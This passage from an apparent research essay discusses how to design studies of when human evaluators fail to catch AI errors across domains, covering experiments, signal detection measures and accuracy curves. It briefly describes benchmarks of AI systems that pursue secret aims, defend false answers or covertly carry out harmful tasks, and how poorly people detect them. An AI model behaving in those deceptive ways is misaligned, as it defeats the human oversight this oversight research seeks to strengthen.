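Their second experiment was much better designed for comparing domains. They paid 106 freelancers to judge the same 48 questions, 12 each from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation, in random order over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

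The guidance didn't help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for the group with guidance and 4 for the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106.

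A spread of 4 points is small, because luck alone would spread the scores by about 6 points if each of 48 answers had an independent 74% chance of being right. Participants probably went along with GPT-4 most of the time, so they got the same questions right and wrong. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have erased most of the differences between good and bad researchers, though this comparison is weak because it rests on ten people who were not assigned at random.

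The researchers chose questions so that GPT-4 was right on nine out of 12 in every domain, so a rater who accepts every answer scores exactly 75% in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. If all raters did this, accuracy would be identical in every domain. Someone testing the broad-wave hypothesis might take that for near-perfect threshold synchrony, when it only reflects how the researchers picked the questions. Rater correlation would also be impossible to calculate, as it was for the raters who all fail at 20 steps. It's still right to show people the AI's answer, because real evaluators always see the output. But a study that does so needs to report accuracy on the wrong outputs separately, and it needs more than three wrong outputs in each domain.

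Recchia and colleagues' main statistical model converged this time, and it offers some evidence on shared item errors. It estimated how much the probability that people gave to the correct answer varied between people and between questions. The standard deviation, in log-odds, was 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions. If the average probability were 50%, a person one standard deviation above average would give the correct answer a probability of 57%, while the correct answer to a question one standard deviation easier than average would get 70%. So the probability depended much more on the question than on the person judging it. A good part of the variation between questions must come from GPT-4 having been right on some and wrong on others.

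The same model estimated zero variation between topics. This is poor evidence that the topics were equally hard to judge, because there were only four and AI accuracy was held equal across them. The model also gave each participant a single number for all 48 questions, so someone who judged law well and surgery badly would have looked average.

Professional experience made no reliable difference either, but this is weak evidence against knowledge gaps as an explanation, because few participants had any such experience. Across both groups and the ten people without AI answers, 16 had worked or studied in medicine, ten had worked or studied in law, and three had learned a constructed language. The researchers also looked for the effect of legal experience on all the questions together, including those about surgery and Lojban, where nobody would expect it to help.

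Recchia and colleagues were most worried by their finding that 20 minutes of research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. This bias could affect judgement in any subject, so it may be a general limit. But the participants' own accounts suggest that both the bias and a lack of subject knowledge played a part. Several counted their failure to find anything against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One had trouble understanding a legal question and sided with the AI because it is usually right. A lawyer might have found the rule that contradicted the AI's answer within a minute, and then the bias would not have affected their judgement.

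The 2026 version links to public code and data, which may allow a first estimate of rater correlation from this experiment without recruiting anyone. If the files include each participant's answer to each question, anyone can score the 106 people separately in the four domains and correlate the scores. The result should be interpreted cautiously because people followed GPT-4 so closely. At least one participant also had somebody else do the task, which the rules allowed, so a row in the data may not always represent one person.

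### Nine sources and three minutes per item

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues drew 1,886 items from nine existing collections and had 420 people answer about 18 each, in random order, in sessions that averaged 53 minutes. Three to five people answered each item. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Participants could search the web and consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the human scores don't measure how well people do unaided.

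| Source | Task | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting an AI tutor with a secret aim | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an AI assistant that defends false answers | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that require searching | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
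| QuALITY (hard questions) | Questions about long stories | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting an AI agent that secretly does a harmful task | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
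| All except SimpleQA | | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Human accuracy ranges from under 10% to nearly 80%, but this range does not establish the domain-by-domain hypothesis, because comparing failure thresholds requires a common scale of difficulty and the study had none. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than SimpleQA for both people and GPT-5-mini. The table would look much the same if every domain had the same threshold and the collections differed only in difficulty. The number of answer choices also varied from two to eleven, so a guess was much more likely to be right on some items than on others.

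The two kinds of limit are mixed together here as well. Participants had about three minutes per item on average, which is far too short to read a QuALITY story, so most of the errors on that source probably came from lack of time. The score of 51.5% is close to the 48.6% that Bowman and colleagues found with their five-minute limit. Three minutes is also short for a graduate-level chemistry question, but most people would get that wrong even with several hours.

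Xu and colleagues did record GPT-5-mini's confidence in its answers, which might serve as a rough scale of difficulty. They selected the items in each source on which it was least confident. On the 122 of these that they used for testing, individual accuracy was 28.4%, down from 43.5% on the full test set. Part of this fall occurred because the selection included a larger share of items from BIG-Bench, where people do badly anyway. If people had been as accurate on the selected items as they were on each source overall, they would have scored about 39%. So the mix of sources explains roughly a third of the fall, and the rest is due to people having difficulty with the same items that the AI was unsure about.

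The fall appeared in seven of the eight sources, from two points on GPQA to 27 on FACTS Search. The exception, Web of Lies, had only four items. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to put items from different domains on one scale. But on the three deception sources, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, and a scale that fails on those sources can't be used to compare the tasks that most resemble oversight.

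People and the model also tended to fail on the same items across the full set. The majority of people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, compared with about 15% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of the overlap arises because a few sources are hard for everyone. Still, the overlap limits how much human evaluators can add. Even someone who knew exactly when to trust the people over GPT-5-mini could only have raised its accuracy from about 69% to about 78%. The researchers' best method for choosing between them raised it to 69.3%.

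A majority vote was more accurate than a single person on most sources, by 11 points on FACTS Search and ten on QuALITY, but it made no difference on Web of Lies. Three people who are each right 73.3% of the time and make independent errors would reach about 82% by majority. The actual majorities stayed at 73.3%, which suggests that people made the same errors. This figure is imprecise because there were only 60 test items. If the result holds, a second and third reader add little in noticing when an AI assistant is defending something false.

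The study can yield a rater correlation only if the same people answered items from several sources. Xu and colleagues don't say outright that they did, but they randomized the order of questions and showed each one with the instructions for its source, which would make little sense otherwise. With 18 items spread over nine sources, each person would have answered about two per source. Having two rather than one allows a comparison within domains, but any one person's score in a domain would be close to meaningless, so an estimate would have to pool all 420 people. The researchers offer the data on request. If the files record the order of the items, they would also suit a study of clustered lapses, since everyone had a one-hour limit and saw the items in random order.

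### Answering a question and judging an answer

Most of these results measure how well people answer questions, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether a given answer is good. This can be easier than answering, since a reader who could not have found the right passage in a long story can confirm a quotation in seconds. But it can also be harder, because a fluent explanation of the wrong answer can persuade someone who would have found the right one herself. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar gap between the two skills in AI models, which often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program even when they can write a correct one.

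This difference probably biases the existing studies in favour of the domain-by-domain hypothesis. An exam question is a few lines long and mainly tests knowledge. It requires little attention or memory, so most mistakes will come from gaps in knowledge. Finding one bad clause in a 40-page memo requires much more of both, and a lawyer could miss the clause despite knowing all the relevant law. People's accuracy could therefore collapse at very different levels of difficulty when they answer law and medicine questions, but at the same length when they check long legal and medical documents.

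Two parts of the evidence are closer to evaluation. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, participants read a worked answer and decided whether to believe it. In three of Xu and colleagues' sources (Hidden Agenda, Web of Lies and SHADE-Arena), people read a transcript and said whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously.

Across those three sources, people were right about 65% of the time. About two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious without reading it would have been right about 66% of the time. Accuracy alone can't distinguish an evaluator who spots deception from one who distrusts everything, and a difference in accuracy between domains may only mean that people are more suspicious of AI in one than in another.

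The answer key for SHADE-Arena, where people scored below 50%, is also questionable. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as honest if the agent had not completed its secret task. An agent that tried to move money to an unauthorized account and failed could therefore have counted as honest, and a participant who noticed the attempt would have lost a point.

People also judge AI answers in experiments on debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. According to Recchia and colleagues' review, debate has helped judges more than a single AI adviser has, at least when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. These experiments mainly compare methods of oversight rather than domains. Kenton and colleagues ran a comparison across many tasks in 2024, according to the review, but their judges were weak language models. Such judges can lack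 knowledge much as people do, but they don't get tired or run short of time, so their results can't show whether human judges would fail in many domains together. Datasets such as FindTheFlaws, which mark the errors in worked solutions, would let researchers give the same task to people.

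## Building the items and assigning the raters

The results of a study that compares domains depend heavily on which domains, errors and raters the researchers choose. Poor choices could make raters appear to fail in many domains at once when they don't, or hide a real failure of this kind.

### Choosing the domains

Threshold synchrony concerns how widely failure thresholds spread across domains, so the number of domains limits how precisely researchers can measure it. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, then even when each one is measured perfectly, four randomly chosen domains give a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value. Eight domains narrow the interval to 0.66 to 2.0 times. Four domains are enough to try out a method, but researchers would need eight or more to conclude much about evaluators in general.

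The domains should also differ in how much knowledge they share. Most specialists in contract law have learned some evidence law too, so thresholds in the two fields could be similar because lawyers have similar gaps in both. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that expert judgement becomes less reliable outside the expert's own field. Even specialists in neighbouring fields can judge differently, as when surgeons who read the same cases as internists leaned heavily towards intervening. Researchers could include close pairs, such as contract law and evidence law, and distant ones, such as contract law and surgery. If only the close pairs have similar thresholds, shared knowledge is the likely reason. If thresholds are just as similar in the distant pairs, a general limit becomes more plausible.

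It's better to include some domains with slow or poor feedback than to use only those where a computer can check the answers, like programming and mathematics, even though the answer keys will be rougher. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a long line of research which found that expertise develops where people get feedback and tends to break down where they don't, as in long-range political prediction. Programmers, for example, learn within seconds that their code has crashed. Specialists are therefore likely to judge unusually well in domains with checkable answers. A study restricted to those domains would probably find later thresholds than a wider study, and might find them closer together, which would overstate the case for a broad wave.

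### Finding out which outputs are correct

Researchers can get expert labels in almost any domain, but the labels become unreliable where the experts themselves start to fail. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had this problem when building *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of worked solutions with marked errors. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong, and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ.

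The researchers set those 97 questions aside, which makes sense for building a clean dataset. In a study of when evaluators fail, though, excluding such questions would remove many of the hardest ones and make experts look more reliable than they are.

Three other sources of answers still work when no expert can judge the output:

- A proof checker is a program that verifies that every step of a formally written proof follows from the rules. It works even if no mathematician can follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and that the version the raters read matches the one the program checked.
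- Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what it should produce. A failed test proves that the program is wrong, but a program that passes may still have a bug that no test reaches. The answer key is therefore surer about the flawed programs than about the correct ones.
- Forecasts eventually resolve, whatever experts thought of them. They can also extend the study to domains where computers can't check the reasoning, for example if a legal memo predicts how a court will rule. But a sound forecast can fail through bad luck, since an event with a 70% chance does not happen three times in ten. Raters would have to judge many forecasts, and researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

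If researchers use automatic checks for coding and mathematics but only expert labels for law and medicine, they can see when specialists fail in the first two domains but will mostly miss such failures in the other two. Adding forecasts of court rulings and patient outcomes would make the comparison fairer.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, found a way to use experts on questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists rule out one wrong option at random. If an AI avoids the ruled-out option a share $q$ of the time, its accuracy is $3q - 2$, so an AI that avoids it 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. This method estimates the AI's overall accuracy without an answer key, but it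 doesn't show which answers are right, so researchers can't use it to score the people who judge those answers.

### Natural and planted errors

At work, evaluators have to catch the natural errors that AI systems make. To use natural errors in a study, researchers first have to find them, and any they miss will be marked as correct in the answer key. Planted errors, which researchers put into an output themselves, avoid this problem and let researchers choose the type and location of each error.

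Planted errors may be easier to catch than errors a model makes on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automatic checker that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Its checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error. The checker withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers a model had produced, and it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of a set of correct ones. People may not show the same gap, but a study should include both natural and planted errors and report the results separately.

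*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for planting errors evenly. To test AI reviewers, the researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. With one exception, every paper received each combination of type and severity once, spread over three copies, and a fourth copy was left clean to count false alarms. The researchers warn that severity levels aren't comparable between types, so a blatant citation error may be harder to notice than a blatant numerical one. If the legal outputs in a study contained mostly citation errors and the medical ones mostly numerical errors, the error types alone could explain a gap between their thresholds.

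Domains can differ in difficulty even when their error types match, and the design should allow this because the study needs to detect knowledge gaps. Under the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 21% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics but nearly 60% in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better. The difference looks like a knowledge gap, but Zubeldia and colleagues had a different AI model plant the errors in each field, so the errors themselves may also have differed. A study comparing domains should use the same planting procedure for all of them.

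Each domain also needs the same share of omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems he tried all missed the same seven, and he had created all seven by deleting information. A rater has to know that a warning belongs in a text to notice that it is missing, so catching omissions probably depends more on knowledge than catching contradictions does.

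Raters also respond to features unrelated to correctness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. If medical outputs are longer and cite more sources than legal ones, raters may accept more errors in medicine for that reason alone.

The easiest way to match correct and flawed outputs within a domain is to make two versions of each output that differ only in the planted error. Half the raters see each version, and nobody sees both. To match outputs across domains, researchers have to select ones with similar length, fluency and number of references.

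### What FindTheFlaws can supply

Much of this material already exists in the five datasets that Recchia and colleagues built.

| Dataset | Material | Where the errors came from | How people or programs confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 put an error into an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed and revised each one |
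| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | The exam's answer key and two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three specialists judged every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and specialists revised most of them | Specialists marked the first wrong step |
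| Python650 | 648 programs | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into half of them | Test cases and two programmers |

CELS is the closest to a ready-made comparison of domains, because the researchers used the same procedure in all four. Its arguments are also similar in length, averaging between 10 and 13 sentences in each domain. But passages that short mainly test knowledge, so anyone testing for general limits would have to place similar errors in much longer documents. They would also need more legal material, because CELS has only five questions on contract law and five on evidence law.

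The share of flawed sentences also differs widely between domains. Among sentences on which the specialists agreed, 31% are flawed in surgery and 68% in Lojban. Someone who accepted every sentence would therefore score 69% in surgery and 32% in Lojban. Researchers can fix this by drawing equal numbers of correct and flawed sentences from each domain.

Even an automatic answer key can involve a judgement call. The correct Lojban sentences had passed a parser, a program that checks grammar, but one of the two Lojban specialists objected that neither option was grammatical in 18 questions. The other explained that Lojban speakers disagree about whether the rule behind this objection matters.

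The errors in these datasets also come from older models, released in 2023 and early 2024. Current models make different and probably subtler mistakes, so a new study should take its outputs from the models that evaluators now have to check. The datasets are still a good source of methods and practice items.

### Making raters locate the error

Raters can reject a flawed output for a bad reason, so they should have to say what is wrong with it. When Recchia and colleagues tested a legal expert on the sentences in CELS, the expert rejected 82% of the flawed ones but gave the same reason as the answer key for only 59%. An AI model compared the reasons and may have made mistakes, but such a wide gap suggests that many correct rejections were partly luck.

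Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as finding the error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared ways of scoring people who had highlighted false statements in the same AI-written texts. When one person's highlights lay entirely inside the wider passages that others had marked, they scored 0.03 out of 1 under a rule that requires identical boundaries, 0.61 under a rule that measures overlap, and 1.00 under a rule that accepts any highlight inside the marked passage. The last rule would also give full marks for highlighting a single letter. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by numbering the sentences or steps and asking raters which number contains the error, provided every domain uses units of similar size. For an omission, raters can write down what is missing.

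Extra work for each flagged error can discourage raters from flagging. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators flagged fewer errors, and so missed more, when they had to correct each one. One remedy is to make accepting an output take work too. In Python650, programmers who rejected a program had to supply one test that it failed, while those who accepted it had to supply four tests that it passed. In law or medicine, a study could require raters who accept an output to name its most doubtful step and explain why that step is sound.

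### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Two raters can be equally good at telling correct outputs from flawed ones and still make very different mistakes, because one flags anything slightly odd and the other flags only what she is sure is flawed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to describe how overseers detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this theory, a rater feels some degree of suspicion about every output and flags any that raises her suspicion above her personal cut-off. Flawed outputs make her more suspicious on average, but her suspicion levels for flawed and correct outputs overlap. Her sensitivity is how far apart those two sets of levels are, and her response bias is where she puts the cut-off.

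To calculate them, researchers need the hit rate $H$, which is the share of flawed outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of correct outputs she flags. The function $z$ turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. Sensitivity is d-prime, and response bias is the criterion, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

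A d-prime of zero means that the rater flags correct and flawed outputs equally often, and higher values mean that she distinguishes them better. The criterion $c$ is zero when she has no bias either way, positive when she is reluctant to flag, and negative when she flags readily. *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination* points out that $c$ does not have this meaning when people choose between two options, so raters should see one output at a time and accept or reject it.

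Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, give figures that show how this works. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos on a scale of 1 to 5. Twelve experts watched 12 videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, then said how far they agreed with the AI's scores. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the scores that were about right:

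$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) = -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.15 - 1.28) = 0.72$$

The experts could tell good scores from bad ones better than their 44% catch rate suggests, because much of the problem was their reluctance to object. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, they would have caught 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the good scores. The normal curves also seem to fit. With a d-prime of 1.13, a planted error should arouse more suspicion than a correct score about 79% of the time, and in the experts' agreement ratings the figure was 77%.

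The planted errors probably required less knowledge from the experts than real ones would, because Dong and colleagues discarded any that required facts from outside the video. The experts did have knowledge gaps. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and all 12 initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Screening errors this way removes much of the evidence for the domain-by-domain hypothesis.

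The same formulas apply to the specialists whom Recchia and colleagues tested on their datasets. The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the others from individual judgements.

| Dataset | Flawed items rejected | Correct items accepted | Right error named | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 44.4% | 91.9% | 34.4% | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| CELS surgery | 89.7% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 2.64 | 0.05 |
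| CELS law | 81.6% | 96.4% | 58.7% | 2.70 | 0.45 |
| CELS Lojban | 86.7% | 98.8% | 86.7% | 3.37 | 0.57 |
| Python650 | 97.8% | 99.1% | Not measured | 4.38 | 0.18 |

The two medical datasets differ from each other far more than surgery differs from law, because the researchers chose hard questions for MedQA and tested the CELS specialists only on sentences that earlier reviewers had agreed about. These results therefore don't show that doctors fail before programmers do. The criterion is positive in every row, though only slightly in surgery, so specialists in all these fields leaned towards accepting what the AI wrote.

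Measuring sensitivity (d-prime) still doesn't separate general limits from knowledge gaps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists too little time, lapses of attention and lack of training among the reasons overseers miss problems, and all three can lower d-prime.

### How a habit of accepting looks like incompetence

Suppose every rater has a d-prime of 2 in both law and medicine. Half the raters are neutral, with a criterion of 0, and the other half accept outputs readily, with a criterion of 1. If half the outputs are flawed, the neutral raters are right 84% of the time in both domains and the accepting raters 74% of the time. Accuracy in law then correlates perfectly with accuracy in medicine. Some raters seem bad at evaluating everything, although all the raters are equally able to tell correct outputs from flawed ones.

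Now suppose three-quarters of the legal outputs and one-quarter of the medical outputs are flawed. The neutral raters still score 84% in both domains, but the accepting raters score 62% in law and 86% in medicine. The correlation changes from 1 to −1, even though every rater judges the same way as before. Every domain therefore needs the same share of correct outputs, and researchers should calculate separate rater correlations for d-prime and the criterion.

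A habit of accepting is still a problem for oversight, because evaluators who approve almost anything fluent in every domain will let errors through in all of them. But this may be easier to fix than a lack of ability, for instance by changing what raters expect or what they earn. Experiments on recognition memory suggest that response bias is a fairly stable trait, so some of a person's bias probably carries over from one domain to another. Attitudes to AI may contribute, since people who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors in *Bias in the Loop*. Researchers could check this with a short questionnaire before the study.

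Raters' expectations about how often the model is wrong can also affect their judgments. Partway through the MedQA work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' stayed at about 54%. Researchers should therefore tell raters in every domain the same thing about the share of flawed outputs. An even mix of flawed and sound outputs makes sensitivity easier to estimate, but probably makes raters more suspicious than they would be at work, where most outputs are fine.

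### Who judges what

The most useful design has specialists from each field judge outputs from every field, including their own. The table gives invented d-prime values for four groups of specialists who judge the same outputs.

| | Legal outputs | Medical outputs | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Programmers | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
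| Mathematicians | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If each group had judged only its own field, researchers would know that lawyers scored 2.4 on law and mathematicians scored 2.0 on mathematics, but not whether lawyers are better evaluators or the legal outputs were easier. The full table shows that the legal outputs were easier, because doctors also scored 0.4 higher on law than on mathematics.

The table also shows that in each domain, specialists score 1.2 higher than people with no related training. Programmers working in mathematics and mathematicians working in code get half of that advantage, as one would expect of neighbouring fields.

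Researchers can then compare lawyers with the other raters as the outputs become harder. If the lawyers keep their advantage in law while everyone else fails, knowledge still makes a large difference. If the lawyers do no better than the others, they may be limited by something legal training doesn't help with, or the material may be beyond what any lawyer knows. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the raters' time and knowledge directly.

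In this design, researchers should calculate rater correlation separately within each group of specialists, such as the lawyers or the doctors, so each group needs many people. If researchers pool the lawyers and doctors, the people who do best on law do worst on medicine. The averages in the table therefore give a correlation of −1 between those two domains, which reflects only who trained in what.

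Yin and colleagues propose having each specialist judge only the options in her own field. This is a sensible use of expensive people when the goal is to assess an AI, but it doesn't let us compare how the same person performs in different domains.

### Order, pay and AI tools

Fatigue can change how readily people flag errors. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Better Understand Cognitive Fatigue*, people doing memory tasks became more reluctant to report a target as they grew more tired. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* found the same effect, though it faded with age and reversed among older people on one task. The average criterion changed much more between sessions, falling from 0.44 in the first to −0.04 in the second.

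Researchers should mix outputs from all the domains in each session, vary the order between raters, and record each rater's order, so that such shifts aren't mistaken for differences between domains.

Pay affects both effort and response bias. A fixed fee per output rewards skimming, and a bonus for each error caught rewards flagging everything. An hourly rate with the same bonus for every correct verdict, whether or not the output was flawed, avoids both problems. The rate should be a similar multiple of what each group normally earns. If lawyers and students receive the same rate, the lawyers may put in less effort, and the results will then understate their ability.

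Raters who secretly use AI tools could distort the results by different amounts in different domains. In the tests that Recchia and colleagues ran, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, judged 84% of the medical exam solutions correctly, compared with 58% for clinicians. On Lojban, the best model judged 84% correctly and the human expert 92%. Copying the AI's verdicts would therefore have made clinicians seem much more accurate than they were and the Lojban expert less accurate. Current models are far more capable, so raters are probably more tempted to use them, and the distortion is probably greater.

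A ban on AI is hard to enforce when raters work at home over several weeks. It is safer to have them work in supervised sessions, on computers that give access only to a fixed set of reference works. Many evaluators use AI at work, so it would be worth having another group judge the same outputs with AI help, as long as researchers report its results separately.

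## Plotting accuracy against difficulty and comparing where domains fail

Once raters have judged outputs in several domains, researchers can plot the raters' accuracy against difficulty in each domain and see where it falls. For the hypothetical raters who misjudge everything longer than 20 steps, the curve would drop vertically at 20 steps. Real raters make a few mistakes on easy outputs and guess right on some very hard ones, so their accuracy starts below 100%, declines gradually, and levels off above zero.

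### The accuracy curve

Perception researchers fit curves of this kind to find out how faint a sound or how small an angle people can detect. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual version, in which accuracy rises as the signal gets stronger. For evaluators, accuracy falls as difficulty $x$ increases:

$$\text{accuracy}(x) = g + \frac{1 - g - l}{1 + e^{s(x - t)}}$$

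- The lapse rate $l$ is the share of very easy outputs that raters still get wrong, so the curve starts at $1 - l$.
- The guessing level $g$ is the accuracy that remains when outputs are far too hard.
- The midpoint $t$ is the difficulty at which accuracy is halfway between those two levels.
- The slope $s$ controls how suddenly accuracy falls.

Solving for $x$ gives the failure threshold for any chosen accuracy $A$ between the floor and the ceiling:

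$$x_A = t + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1 - l - A}{A - g}$$

With $g = 0.5$, $l = 0.05$ and $s = 1$, the fraction for 80% accuracy is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Accuracy therefore falls below 80% at $x = t - 0.69$.

Two domains with the same midpoint can have different failure thresholds if their lapse rates differ. Raising the lapse rate from 0.05 to 0.15 moves the threshold from $t - 0.69$ to $t - 1.79$. At a lapse rate of 0.2 or more, raters' accuracy never exceeds 80%, even on the easiest outputs. A domain with dull material could therefore seem to fail early just because raters' attention lapses, so a study should report midpoints and lapse rates as well as thresholds.

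The slope also has a useful interpretation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derive a curve of this shape for AI models, and their reasoning works equally well for people. Suppose that judging an output means following $N$ steps, and that a rater can follow $B$ steps on a given occasion before she loses the thread. She succeeds if $B$ is at least $N$. If $\log B$ varies around $t$ according to a logistic distribution with scale $\sigma$, and $x$ is $\log N$, her chance of success is

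$$\Pr(\log B \ge x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(x - t)/\sigma}}$$

This is the accuracy curve without guesses or lapses, with a slope of $1/\sigma$. A steep curve means that the number of steps people can follow barely varies. A shallow curve may mean that each rater is erratic, or that each rater fails suddenly but at a different point. Only a model with separate rater effects can distinguish these two cases.

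Researchers can estimate the lapse rate by including outputs so easy that anyone paying attention would judge them correctly. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that inattentive raters will still get about half of these right by luck, so someone whose attention fails on 5% of trials scores 97.5%. A handful of easy items gives only a crude estimate. Each participant in *Psychophysics with children* had 16, so a single mistake implied that attention had failed 12.5% of the time. In the same study's simulations, fitting the whole curve gave less biased thresholds than two common shortcuts that choose each new item based on the participant's earlier answers.

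Pay can change the shape of the curve. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) fitted curves in which one of the two lapse rates fell from 21% to 1% as incentives rose. People also became more sensitive, but the threshold stayed at 0.50. That threshold is the point where people switch from one answer to the other in a symmetric task, so there was no reason to expect pay to move it. Pay could well move an evaluator's failure threshold, at least by changing the lapse rate and the slope.

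### Accuracy below chance

Perception researchers often fix $g$ at 0.5 when participants choose between two options. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* does this because the options come in random order, so someone who can't tell them apart should be right half the time. This assumption doesn't hold for AI outputs, because a flawed output usually comes with reasons to believe it.

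In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some of them after reading explanations from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time. On the same claims, accuracy was 49% for people who saw no evidence and 54% for people who saw retrieved passages. A curve with its floor fixed at 50% can't pass through 35%, so fitting one to these results would distort its other parameters.

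The floor also affects the threshold. Suppose two domains have the same midpoint, with $l = 0.05$ and $s = 1$ in both, but accuracy on the hardest outputs settles at 50% in one and 20% in the other. Accuracy falls below 80% at $t - 0.69$ in the first domain and at $t - 1.39$ in the second. Researchers who fix $g$ at 0.5 could easily misread this as a difference in the midpoint.

A single curve for all outputs can also hide the problem. If half of the difficult outputs are flawed, a rater who accepts all of them will be 50% accurate. Researchers should fit separate curves to correct and flawed outputs, or plot d-prime.

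In the ChatGPT experiment, participants disagreed with 35% of the wrong explanations and 13% of the correct ones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.74 and a criterion of about 0.76. They could distinguish correct explanations from wrong ones to some extent, but their accuracy on the wrong ones fell below chance because they rarely disagreed with ChatGPT.

Dong and colleagues report that experts checking AI scores for teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With the overall false-alarm rate of 10%, d-prime is 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. Plotted against error size, these values form almost a straight line, which crosses 1 at about 2.8 points. But points on a teaching score have no equivalent in surgery or contract law, so this threshold can't be compared with one from another domain.

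### Choosing a scale of difficulty

Comparing thresholds requires a scale on which a legal memo and a mathematical proof can be equally difficult. None of the several candidate scales is fully satisfactory.

Counting reasoning steps works well for proofs and some programs. In medicine and law it's much less clear what a step is, and a specialist may see at once what a beginner works out in five steps. Adding steps can also make a task harder without making any part of it harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. Someone who gets each addition right 95% of the time would get the whole exercise right only 60% of the time.

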